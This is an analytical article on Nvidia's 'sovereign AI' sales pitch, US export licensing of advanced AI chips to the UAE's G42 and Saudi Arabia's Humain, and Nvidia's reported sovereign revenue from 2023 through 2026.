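# Nvidia's sovereign AI pitch and its role in US chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

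## The chips, the Gulf buyers and the US export rules

Sovereign AI is Nvidia's name for a country's ability to produce artificial intelligence with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Nvidia, a California company, is the leading designer of the processors that train and run large AI models, and since 2023 it has told governments that every country needs this ability. Two of its most ambitious customers are the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. In May 2025, while President Donald Trump was touring the Gulf, they announced plans for data centres that would hold hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The main Emirati project was a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which Trump and the Emirati president unveiled on 15 May, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

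Exporting these chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia requires permission from the US government, which has granted it in stages and with conditions. A headline figure may therefore refer to chips that have been announced, licensed, delivered or switched on, and these totals differ widely. In November 2025, the Saudi buyer's stated plans were about seventeen times what its licence allowed.

### Chips, racks and megawatts

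An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic behind AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. A central processing unit (CPU), the main processor of an ordinary computer, works through a few complicated tasks quickly. A graphics processing unit (GPU), first designed for video games, suits AI far better because it does thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Nearly all the chips in the Gulf deals are Nvidia GPUs of the Blackwell generation.

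Buyers want Nvidia's chips partly for their speed and partly for the networking and software that go with them. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so the connections between GPUs matter about as much as the GPUs themselves, and Nvidia sells both. Its GB300 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack in which 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs share a fast link called NVLink, and Nvidia also supplies the network cards and management software. Most AI developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving them to a rival's chips takes time and money.

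Nvidia advertises a 50-fold rise in output over Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, but it gets that figure by multiplying a tenfold gain in speed for each user by a fivefold gain in output per megawatt, and the figures are projections for one model. As a simpler comparison, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time* reports that a GB300 rack does about 50 per cent more work than the GB200 rack it replaced.

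Data-centre builders generally announce the electrical power a site can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), rather than the number of chips, because power is usually what limits how many chips fit. Comparing a chip licence with a campus plan therefore requires an estimate of power per chip. In May 2025 Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Rand Corporation think tank, estimated that the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus "would support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200s", as quoted in The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*. That is 5 million kW divided by 2.5 million chips, or 2 kW each. The B200 is a Blackwell GPU, and the GB300 uses an upgraded version of it.

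That is more than the chip itself consumes, as expected. According to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*, a 72-GPU rack of the earlier GB200 type draws 120 kW, or about 1.7 kW per GPU including the CPUs and networking. Cooling and power conversion losses account for the rest. Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, provide a second check. For one large site, it equates 200 MW of power for computing equipment with 253,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common measure. Nvidia's published figures for 16-bit arithmetic make a GB300 GPU about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the site's capacity would equal roughly 101,000 GB300 GPUs, each using just under 2 kW.

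The rule is rough, and 2 kW per chip is probably too low. Heim wrote "up to" 2.5 million chips, which makes 2 kW a minimum. The GB300 also draws more power than the B200. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB300 NVL72 AI server in the flesh at Computex 2025* gives 1.4 kW for the GPU alone, which leaves only 0.6 kW for everything around it, in a region where cooling is difficult for much of the year. Epoch AI's figure excludes cooling, whereas a developer who announces "1 GW" may mean either the computing equipment or the whole site. An error of about a fifth in either direction would not be surprising. The rule also estimates only how many chips a building could power, which may be far more than the number installed.

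SiliconANGLE (2025) reported an opening capacity of 200 MW for Stargate UAE, the cluster that OpenAI and its partners plan for the Abu Dhabi campus.

| Blackwell GPUs | Racks of 72 | Site power at 2 kW each | Where the figure comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | about 490 | 70 MW | Each company's US approval of November 2025 |
| 100,000 | about 1,400 | 200 MW | Planned first phase of Stargate UAE |
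| 500,000 | about 6,900 | 1 GW | Stargate UAE in full |
| 2.5 million | about 34,700 | 5 GW | The whole Abu Dhabi campus |

### What "35,000 GB300s" counts

In November 2025 the US government approved chip sales to one Emirati and one Saudi company. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* put the amount at "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The wording does not make clear whether the two companies share that total, but Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported 35,000 for each. The table's top row therefore uses the per-company figure.

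How many GPUs each company may buy depends on what Commerce counted as one GB300. Strictly, the name refers to a "superchip", a circuit board that carries several processors. The older GB200 board held one CPU and two GPUs. The computing specialist Glenn Lockwood, who photographed the new board at Nvidia's 2025 conference, found two CPUs and four GPUs on it. Nvidia's own description, reproduced in OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, lists 18 superchips in a rack of 72 GPUs, which also works out to four GPUs each. If Commerce was counting boards, each company may buy 140,000 GPUs, enough to fill a 280 MW site. With two GPUs per board, as on the GB200, the total would be 70,000.

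The price suggests, though only weakly, that Commerce was counting single GPUs. A Reuters report carried by KFGO valued 35,000 Blackwells at about $1 billion, or some $29,000 each. If each were a four-GPU board, a GPU would cost about $7,000, which is far too low given that TweakTown's price of $3.7 million to $4 million for a full rack works out at more than $50,000 per GPU, including the surrounding equipment. The evidence is weak because Reuters presumably multiplied 35,000 by the going price of a chip, in which case its total reflects how its reporters read the statement and is little guide to what Commerce meant.

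Based on ordinary usage, the sensible reading is 35,000 GPUs for each company, and the conversions that follow assume it. Commerce wrote "chips", and the trade press regularly uses "GB300" to mean one GPU, as TweakTown does when it describes a rack of "72 x GB300" GPUs. The actual number could differ, because the word "equivalent" suggests that a buyer could take a different mix of models with the same total computing power, and Commerce did not publish the formula.

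### G42, MGX and Humain

G42, a state-backed Abu Dhabi company, is at the centre of the Emirati plans. It is building the 5 GW campus and runs a cloud business, Core42, that rents computing power to customers. MGX, an investment company also tied to the Abu Dhabi state, puts money into AI. EnterpriseAM describes it as a backer of OpenAI and a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. In 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chaired both companies. The difference between them matters for export licensing because G42 mainly takes delivery of chips and runs them, while MGX mainly owns stakes in other companies.

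Washington distrusted G42 for years because of its links with China. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a May 2025 Reuters story published by KSL, reports that G42 began removing Chinese hardware from its systems and selling its Chinese investments under American pressure, and that Microsoft then agreed in 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in the company. The two companies said that security assurances backed the deal. Besides the money, G42 gained an American partner that had a great deal to lose if the assurances failed.

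In July 2026, The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) still referred to G42's "alleged history of technology transfers to China". Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both do business in the UAE, and a source told Reuters in early 2025 that organised smugglers had moved AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE. The Reuters story did not connect G42 with the smuggling. The risk of chips leaking through the UAE and the allegations about G42 are reasons to attach conditions to a licence, but they fall well short of proving that G42 would break those conditions.

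Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025 as a subsidiary of the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, according to Salaam Gateway. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and Humain. The company's job is to build the country's AI industry, including data centres, largely from scratch. By November 2025, it was talking about buying 600,000 Nvidia chips.

### How a US export licence works

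The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive American technology. A licence permits an exporter to send a controlled item to a named recipient. The exporter, which may be a chip company, a server maker or a cloud provider moving equipment to its own site abroad, ordinarily applies for the licence, although Commerce described the Gulf companies in November 2025 as "receiving approvals". The application must identify the ultimate consignee, who will take final delivery of the goods, and the end users, who will use them. In a data centre these can be different companies.

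BIS issues or refuses the licence, but a 1995 executive order lets the departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications and escalate disagreements, ultimately to the president. The outcome depends largely on the standard that officials apply. Under a "presumption of denial", as the lawyer Dilyn Loveless explains in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, most applications fail automatically. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each one on its merits. A government can therefore open or close a market by changing the standard, without changing the licence requirement.

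Approval usually comes with conditions. The Gulf licences of November 2025 capped the quantity of chips and required both companies to meet what the Commerce Department called "rigorous security and reporting requirements", with BIS checking compliance for as long as the arrangement lasts. US export rules also continue to apply after the chips arrive. They cover "reexport", shipment from one foreign country to another, and "transfer (in-country)", a change of user or use within the same country. G42 could therefore need US permission to sell a rack of chips to another company in Abu Dhabi.

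Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item and the destination. The regulations sort destinations into Country Groups by how far Washington trusts each government. Group A:5 gets the most favourable treatment. The D groups carry extra restrictions related to national security (D:1), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5, which includes China). A country can be in several groups at once. Until July 2026 the UAE was in the fairly relaxed Group B but also in D:3 and D:4, so its importers could use some licence exceptions but not others.

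The United States began restricting advanced chips for China in October 2022, but the obvious way around the restrictions was to buy the chips through a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore extended the controls. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to most countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. This covered the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which were both in D:4. Officials had drawn up the D:4 list because of concerns about missiles, and they reused it for countries where they wanted to review chip shipments in advance.

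The 2023 rules also included a test based on where a company is headquartered. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that an exporter needs a licence for any customer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent company's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the customer is located. The test therefore covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai, regardless of the UAE's relations with the United States.

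### The AI Diffusion Rule and what BIS has enforced since

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a single worldwide system. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on 15 January 2025, required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy with few limits. China, Russia and other adversaries remained shut out. Everyone else fell into a middle tier, which according to The National included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel and Switzerland. Each country in that tier was capped at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and the rule's abstract in the Federal Register also mentions a separate authorisation for data centres that had passed a security review. At 2.5 H100s to one GB300, the cap comes to about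 20,000 GB300s. In November 2025, G42 alone obtained a licence for well over that number.

Exporters were due to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that date, with Trump already in Riyadh, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it, and the agency promised a formal repeal and a replacement. Nvidia had campaigned against the rule from the start.

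Kessler's order in May 2025 removed a cap that had not yet taken effect but left the 2023 licence requirement in place, so every large sale to G42 or Humain still needed permission from BIS.

The press release could not repeal the regulation, so the worldwide requirement stayed on the books for eighteen months while BIS declined to enforce it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was a rule and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought the practical effect would be small because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce the requirement.

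The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 headquarters test into the same section of the regulations as the new worldwide requirement, and some exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing both. On 31 May 2026, the agency replied that the headquarters test had applied all along. It added that "bona fide operators of data centers" could keep running the chips they already had until further notice, but it did not define the phrase.

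*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register in July 2026, gives the clearest account of what BIS was enforcing by then. Citing its statements of 13 May 2025 and 31 May 2026, the agency wrote that it applied the licence requirement for the most advanced chips in two situations. The first was a shipment to a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country was also in one of the trusted groups, A:5 or A:6. The second was a shipment anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The rules still required a licence for a buyer in France or Japan with no such parent, but BIS was not enforcing that requirement.

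Saudi Arabia was in D:4, so Humain's suppliers still had to apply for licences. The same notice moved the UAE from the D groups to A:5. Under BIS's own formula, that would have ended the licence requirement for the whole country, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name. It exempted only the Emirati government and a short list of approved entities, including G42 and Core42.

BIS formally repealed the worldwide requirement in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). (The rule uses "super intelligence" where older ones use "artificial intelligence", because an executive order now requires it.) It also restored the earlier requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. This brought the text of the regulations back into line with BIS's practice.

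The agency also extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw an unusual risk that chips would be diverted to someone not allowed to have them. It also began to control remote access, in which a customer uses chips over a network without importing them. Until then, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, American export controls did not stop a foreign data centre from renting time on its chips to a Chinese company that could not legally import them. For Gulf operators that rent out computing power, the remote access rule may matter more than the wider licence requirement.

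### Main dates

- **17 November 2023:** The US licence requirement for advanced AI chips extends to the UAE and Saudi Arabia.
- **April 2024:** Microsoft agrees to invest $1.5 billion in G42.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **13 May 2025:** BIS announces the rule's rescission and stops its enforcement.
- **15 May 2025:** The US and Emirati presidents unveil the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi.
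- **22 May 2025:** OpenAI, G42, Nvidia and other partners announce Stargate UAE.
- **19 November 2025:** The Commerce Department authorises up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain.
- **31 May 2026:** BIS confirms that companies with Chinese parents need a licence wherever they are.
- **10 July 2026:** The UAE moves to Country Group A:5, and approved entities there can import advanced chips without a licence.
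- **19 November 2026:** BIS formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and begins to control remote access.

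## What Nvidia tells governments, and what it earns from them

Nvidia was selling sovereign AI well before the Gulf agreements, and its early examples came from elsewhere. In November 2023 Colette Kress, the company's chief financial officer, told investors that many countries were recognizing the need for their own AI infrastructure. She expected the market to be worth several billion dollars over the next few years. In India, she said, Nvidia was working with the government and with Infosys, Reliance and Tata, and in France the cloud provider Scaleway was building a regional service on Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted more than $30 billion of sovereign revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, far more than Kress had forecast.

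### From Dubai to Davos

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, gave the argument its best-known form in February 2024, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. He told the audience that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. *NVIDIA CEO*, a post by Caulfield on the company's blog, quotes him as saying that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". His interviewer, Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, asked what he would do as the leader of a developing country. Huang recommended building infrastructure and turning the country's language and data into a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. He added that this was neither very costly nor very hard.

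Al Olama replied that the UAE fully shared this vision and was already creating language models and gathering computing power. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute had released its first Falcon models the year before. The talk is therefore poor evidence that Huang gave the Emiratis the idea, although their programme gained a prominent supporter.

Nvidia later reworded its blog post about the talk. An early copy, which advertises a March 2024 conference, is titled "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI". In a later copy, which advertises an October conference in Berlin, the title is "Every Country Needs AI". Nvidia also removed "sovereign" from the subtitle and replaced "sovereign AI" in the second paragraph with "AI adapted for each country". Huang's quotations are the same in both copies, and neither includes an explanation for the change. Kress and Huang both still used the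 term "sovereign AI" with investors in 2026.

In June 2025 Huang made the argument in London, Paris and Berlin, where he met the heads of government or state. He told the British that they had plenty of AI researchers and start-ups but lacked computing infrastructure of their own. In Paris he spoke of "intelligence infrastructure" that every country would use, as Nvidia reported, and announced an industrial AI cloud in Germany on which European manufacturers could simulate and automate their work. He still talked about language and culture, but he now also promised more productive factories.

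By January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Huang was urging governments to treat AI as basic infrastructure, like roads or electricity. He called a country's language and culture its natural resource. He also described AI as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. Separating the layers helps in judging the pitch, because a country can own some and rent or import the others.

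### Which arguments call for chips at home

Huang tends to move quickly from claiming that a country needs its own AI to claiming that it needs its own data centres. A government could instead rent processors from a cloud company, at home or abroad, and use them to run an open model, which anyone may download and modify. Whether this would be enough depends on which of Huang's reasons the government cares about.

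A country can rent the computers it needs to build an AI system that knows its language and culture, as the UAE had shown before Huang spoke in Dubai. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute trained its largest Falcon model on up to 4,096 Nvidia GPUs rented from Amazon. That year a G42 company and an Abu Dhabi university also trained Jais, a model for Arabic and English, on a supercomputer in California that used chips from Cerebras, a competitor of Nvidia. Emirati institutions owned both models, but neither was trained in a data centre of Nvidia chips in the Emirates.

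A country starting today could do it for much less by training an existing open model further on local text. Nvidia itself recommends this. In Paris, Huang presented Nemotron, the company's family of open models, as a starting point for systems tuned to local needs.

He has also become more precise about what a country should build for itself. During Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, he said that "you should rent intelligence, strong intelligence, smart intelligence, wherever you can", and that he encouraged his own staff to do so. He added that every country and every large company does need to build specialised AI that draws on its own knowledge, and that good open models have made this possible. This claim is more modest than the one he made in Dubai, and more convincing. It gives a country a reason to own a model, but that model could still run on chips owned by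 someone else.

Treating data as a national resource makes a somewhat stronger case for sovereign AI. Data is only loosely comparable to oil or minerals, because using it doesn't deplete it. A ministry can send a copy to a rented machine abroad, train a model on it and bring the model home. But many governments would refuse to send out copies of health records, tax files or military intelligence, and would want the machine in their own country. An American cloud company could build a data centre there, but American courts can order it to hand over data it holds abroad, so a cautious government would want a local operator.

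That seems a sound reason for a country to have some AI chips under its own control, though it does not need many. Gefion, Denmark's national AI supercomputer, opened in 2024 with 1,528 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. A country with strict rules for sensitive records might want several machines of that size, which together would still use far less than a gigawatt of power.

The comparison with electricity is weaker than it sounds. Every country needs a reliable supply of electricity, but many import some of it, and most buy their turbines from abroad. AI is easier to import, since text and images can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second at almost no cost. A power station also runs for decades with the same main equipment, whereas Nvidia releases a new generation of chips roughly every year. Kress told investors that the owners of a planned American site with a 20-year life could upgrade its computing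 equipment repeatedly. A government that builds a national AI data centre should expect to keep buying chips for it.

The comparison helps Huang in one respect. Countries pay for spare power stations because they do not trust the market to have electricity for sale in a crisis, and AI chips have been scarce for years. Kress said in August 2026 that every cloud Nvidia served was using its chips fully, and that she expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028. Rents have risen as a result. *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), an account of Nvidia's November call by the Chinese finance portal 东方财富网, reports that customers who renewed long rentals of Hopper chips were paying up to twice the original price, and that the rent for a B300, the GPU used in the GB300, had risen by more than 60 per cent since its launch.

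A government that bought its Hopper chips in 2023 avoided those rent increases. The figures come from Nvidia, which gains if customers regard its chips as a good investment, but shortage is probably still the best practical reason for a country to own chips. It is a weaker reason to keep them at home. Chips in Norway would protect a Gulf state from rising rents just as well as chips in Abu Dhabi, although the Norwegian government could interfere with them.

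The pitch has become most outdated on cost. Huang's remark in Dubai that AI is "not that costly" is fair for a machine like Gefion, but not for the data centres Nvidia now hopes to fill. Kress put Nvidia's potential sales per gigawatt at about $18 billion for Hopper chips, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, which began shipping in August 2026. Huang estimated the full cost of a gigawatt at $60 billion, about twice what it was five years earlier. At that price, the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would cost $300 billion.

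The output of AI chips has become cheaper. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Nvidia says that a token from Vera Rubin costs 35 times less than one from the best Blackwell systems. Renters benefit too. The market price of tokens fell by nearly 60 per cent between May and November 2026, according to 东方财富网, even though the price of renting a GPU rose, because newer models and software get more tokens out of each hour on a chip. A government that mainly wants a good AI assistant for its civil servants can therefore buy the service more cheaply every few months, while one that wants to train and run its own models has to pay more for rented machines and has a better reason to consider owning them.

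Huang's warning against leaving AI to others is the most direct argument for a country owning its AI. In Dubai he urged leaders not to let anyone mystify the technology, and said some people were doing so to make countries rely on them. A foreign company that controls a model can indeed raise its price, change its rules or withdraw it, whereas a country that runs an open model on its own machines could keep using it. But Nvidia is a foreign company too, and its Gulf customers need the US government's permission to buy its chips. A buyer therefore exchanges one dependence for another, and whether it is better off is disputed.

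These arguments don't establish how many chips a government should buy. Sensitive records, a national language model and a reserve against shortages might together justify a facility of tens of megawatts in a small country, and perhaps more in a large one. They cannot justify several gigawatts for the UAE, which has about 11 million people. A campus that size makes sense mainly as an export business, in which a country with cheap energy and plenty of capital sells computing power to customers elsewhere. This may be a good business, but it has little to do with codifying a country's culture.

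### How a speech becomes an order

Nvidia usually approaches national leaders first. In the six months before the Dubai summit, Huang had met leaders in Canada, France, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam. Nvidia later named Canada, France, Singapore, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom as its main sources of sovereign revenue. Only the first three were on that itinerary. The visits may have helped, but those three are also rich countries with established technology companies, and they would probably have bought many AI chips anyway.

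On the day of Huang's talk in Dubai, Moro Hub, a subsidiary of the city's electricity and water authority, announced that it had agreed to build a data centre with Nvidia. The two companies must have been negotiating for some time, so the speech helped publicise a sale that was already under way.

The buyer is usually a company, not the government. In August 2026 Kress said that Nvidia made its sovereign sales "primarily through the regional neoclouds", which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. She gave examples from Armenia, Taiwan, India, Australia, Malaysia and several African countries. She explained that a government will give a local cloud company land and electricity on terms it would never offer a foreign hyperscaler, one of the few giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

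Telecoms companies and national champions do the same job. They already have buildings, power connections and a long relationship with the state. Nvidia partnered with Deutsche Telekom on the German industrial cloud, which was planned to have 10,000 Blackwell GPUs. In July 2026, Nvidia announced a partnership with Noetra, which Kress described as Japan's national AI company. The government's own part can be small. When Nvidia announced in October 2025 that South Korea would install more than 260,000 GPUs, the government's share was about 50,000, and the rest were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver.

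Nvidia has its own reasons to prefer this arrangement. The hyperscalers are its largest customers, but several of them design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. National and regional buyers rarely have the engineers or the volume to do the same. In May, during Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang told investors that custom chips are almost absent from this part of the market because these customers want complete systems, and that Nvidia's share of it was very large. A country that rents from Amazon may run some of its work on Amazon's chips, whereas a cloud it builds itself will probably run almost entirely on Nvidia's. The advice may still be right, but Nvidia would have reason to give it whether or not it suited the country.

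The buyer orders an "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre built to produce AI output. It typically comes in stages. Mistral, the French AI company, announced a first phase of 18,000 Nvidia chips at the time of Huang's visit to Paris, with more sites to follow. Nvidia supplies standard designs, called DSX, which Kress said help neoclouds start operating sooner and at a lower cost per token. Building in stages lets the buyer stop if it does not find customers. It also favours Nvidia for the next stage, because the building, cooling and network already suit its racks.

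Training and software strengthen that advantage. In 2025 Nvidia was opening technology centres in Finland, Germany, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom to teach AI skills and support quantum computing. It was also working with European governments, telecoms companies and cloud providers to introduce Lepton, a service developers use to find and rent Nvidia chips, and it offered toolkits for building AI agents. Its Nemotron models are open, so a government that adapts one can keep the result. Huang said in August 2026 that nearly all open models run on Nvidia hardware, so a country that embraces open models tends to order Nvidia's chips. A month later the company agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models.

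For buyers without a rich state behind them, the last obstacle is money. Banks will usually finance a data centre only if a reliable tenant has promised to rent all of it for years, and a new regional cloud company seldom has one. In August 2026 Kress described how Nvidia addresses this: it promises to pay for part of the data centre's capacity whether or not anyone uses it, which bankers call a take-or-pay commitment. This guarantees the owner a minimum income, so lenders are willing to fund the project. In return Nvidia receives a share of the rental income above the minimum. Kress said the company was not making loans, and that it "get[s] paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent.

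This arrangement makes projects possible that would otherwise fail, but it also makes them harder to call "sovereign", because the country provides the land and electricity while an American supplier guarantees the income and takes a share of the proceeds. Nvidia also takes on the risk that the chips will sit idle. Eastmoney (东方财富网) put the company's guarantees of all kinds at $118 billion in November 2026 and noted that those for neoclouds take effect only under certain conditions. Gulf buyers probably need this help less, since state funds with hundreds of billions of dollars back them.

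### What the sales are worth

Nvidia gave a dollar figure for its fiscal 2026 sovereign revenue, but it has mostly given growth rates for the quarters since then.

| When reported | Period | Sovereign revenue | Nvidia's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Fiscal 2026, to January 2026 | More than $30 billion | $215.9 billion |
| May 2026 | February to April | Up more than 80% on a year earlier | $82 billion |
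| August 2026 | May to July | More than tripled on a year earlier, up 35% on the previous quarter | $96 billion |
| November 2026 | August to October | Nearly tripled on a year earlier | $116 billion |

The $30 billion was about 14 per cent of the year's total, and 50 per cent more than the $20 billion that Kress had forecast in August 2025. She named customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main source. The Gulf deals had little to do with the growth of Nvidia's sovereign business up to that point. Kress did not list the Gulf because Washington approved the sales to G42 and Humain only in November 2025, about nine weeks before the fiscal year ended. At her rate of $25 billion per gigawatt and 2 kW per chip, all 70,000 chips would have brought in about $3.5 billion, less than an eighth of the sovereign total, even if Nvidia had delivered them in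 that time.

The figure for November 2026 is the least certain because it comes from 东方财富网's Chinese summary, which gives one growth rate for sovereign AI and physical AI, Nvidia's name for robots, self-driving cars and similar machines. Nvidia's official release confirms the quarter's total of $115.8 billion. Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) recounts that Kress presented the results as interim chief executive because Huang had resigned five days earlier. The board's chair said on the call that the board did not intend to bring him back, but Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

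The growth rates reported in May and August also imply that sovereign revenue fell by around 15 per cent or more between the first and second quarters of fiscal 2026, while Nvidia's total revenue was rising. If sovereign revenue in the first quarter is set at 100, it was a little over 180 a year later, and about 245 to 255 after rising by another 35 per cent in the following quarter. That was more than three times the figure for the second quarter of fiscal 2026, which must therefore have been at most about 85. The business may depend on a few large orders, so that a single delivery can greatly change a quarter's revenue, or Nvidia may have changed what it counts. In either case, "more than tripled" partly reflects a weak quarter a year earlier, and the 80 per cent growth reported in May may be a better guide to the trend.

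It is hard to tell which explanation is right because Kress did not define a sovereign customer in her prepared remarks in May or August. Nvidia's definition of sovereign AI describes a goal for a country and does not settle whether a sale to a private cloud company counts. A strict definition would include only governments and state-owned companies. Kress's remark about regional neoclouds suggests a much looser one that may include private companies because they are local and have some official support.

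Nvidia's new revenue categories do not show how much it earns from governments. Since May 2026 it has split data-centre revenue between hyperscalers and all other customers, a group it calls ACIE, for AI clouds, industrial and enterprise. ACIE brought in $40 billion in the quarter reported in August, almost half of data-centre revenue, but it combines sovereign customers with start-ups, banks, carmakers and neoclouds. Governments accounted for about a seventh of the company's revenue in fiscal 2026, even by Nvidia's own loose count. Huang often mentions sovereign AI when he talks about ACIE, so a listener could easily conclude that governments account for most of that group's revenue.

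In May 2026 Kress said that Nvidia's AI infrastructure was in use in nearly 40 countries with a combined economic output of $50 trillion. She said this directly after giving the growth in sovereign revenue, but she was describing Nvidia's AI infrastructure in general, so the figure is not a count of sovereign deals.

The list of countries may also mislead, because a customer's address may not be where its chips are. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025 attributed 18 per cent of revenue to Singapore based on billing addresses, but said that less than 2 per cent came from goods shipped there. Nebius, one of the neoclouds that Nvidia says it helped to build, is based in the Netherlands. In September 2025 it agreed to supply Microsoft with at least $17.4 billion of computing power from a data centre in New Jersey. Kress named countries but not customers, so outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia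 counted chips for that site as Dutch sovereign revenue. If it did, its sovereign total includes sales for an American data centre serving an American company.

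## The UAE agreement, from the May 2025 framework to licence-free imports

On 15 May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, the agreement behind the Abu Dhabi campus. Permission to buy chips has since moved faster than construction. From July 2026 a few approved companies could import any number of Nvidia's best chips without a licence, but the first 200 MW of the campus was only entering its test phase in December.

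### What the two governments published

According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus in Abu Dhabi would cover 10 square miles and have 5 GW of capacity, beginning with a 1 GW data centre on which work had already started. G42 would build the campus, which would use nuclear, solar and gas power, and several American companies would help to run it. The department stressed that nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 km of the UAE, close enough for American cloud companies to serve them from the campus with little delay.

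Emirati institutions have little role in the plans for operating the data centres. The computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. This seems closer to a large overseas expansion of the American cloud industry than to the national AI factory Huang describes in his speeches, although the "approved" providers could include Emirati ones such as Core42.

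In return, the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). A 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would therefore oblige the Emiratis to support at least 5 GW in the United States, which would cost about $300 billion by Huang's estimate. The Emirati share could be far smaller, because "finance" might mean a loan or a minority stake, and the White House did not explain how much of a project an Emirati fund had to pay for before the whole project counted towards the commitment.

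Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* describes the bargain as dollar-for-dollar matching, but the published commitment is to match the size and power of the data centres. A gigawatt of older chips costs much less than a gigawatt of new ones, so the two versions could require quite different amounts of spending.

The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' own four-paragraph account, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), includes the 1 GW data centre and the 5 GW campus but leaves out the promise to match them in America. It adds a joint effort to make it easier for UAE funds to invest in the United States, which the Emiratis wanted. The two governments also agreed to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the framework and monitor progress.

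None of these accounts gives the number of chips. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* noted at the time that the White House and State Department had not indicated which chips the campus would use.

### The 500,000 chips a year

Reuters and other news organisations reported the agreement's best-known figure, that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs a year starting in 2025. EnterpriseAM gave 2027 as the end of the period. Two days before the announcement, Fortune (2025) reported that Washington was considering a total of more than a million. The figures are compatible, since three years at the full rate would total 1.5 million.

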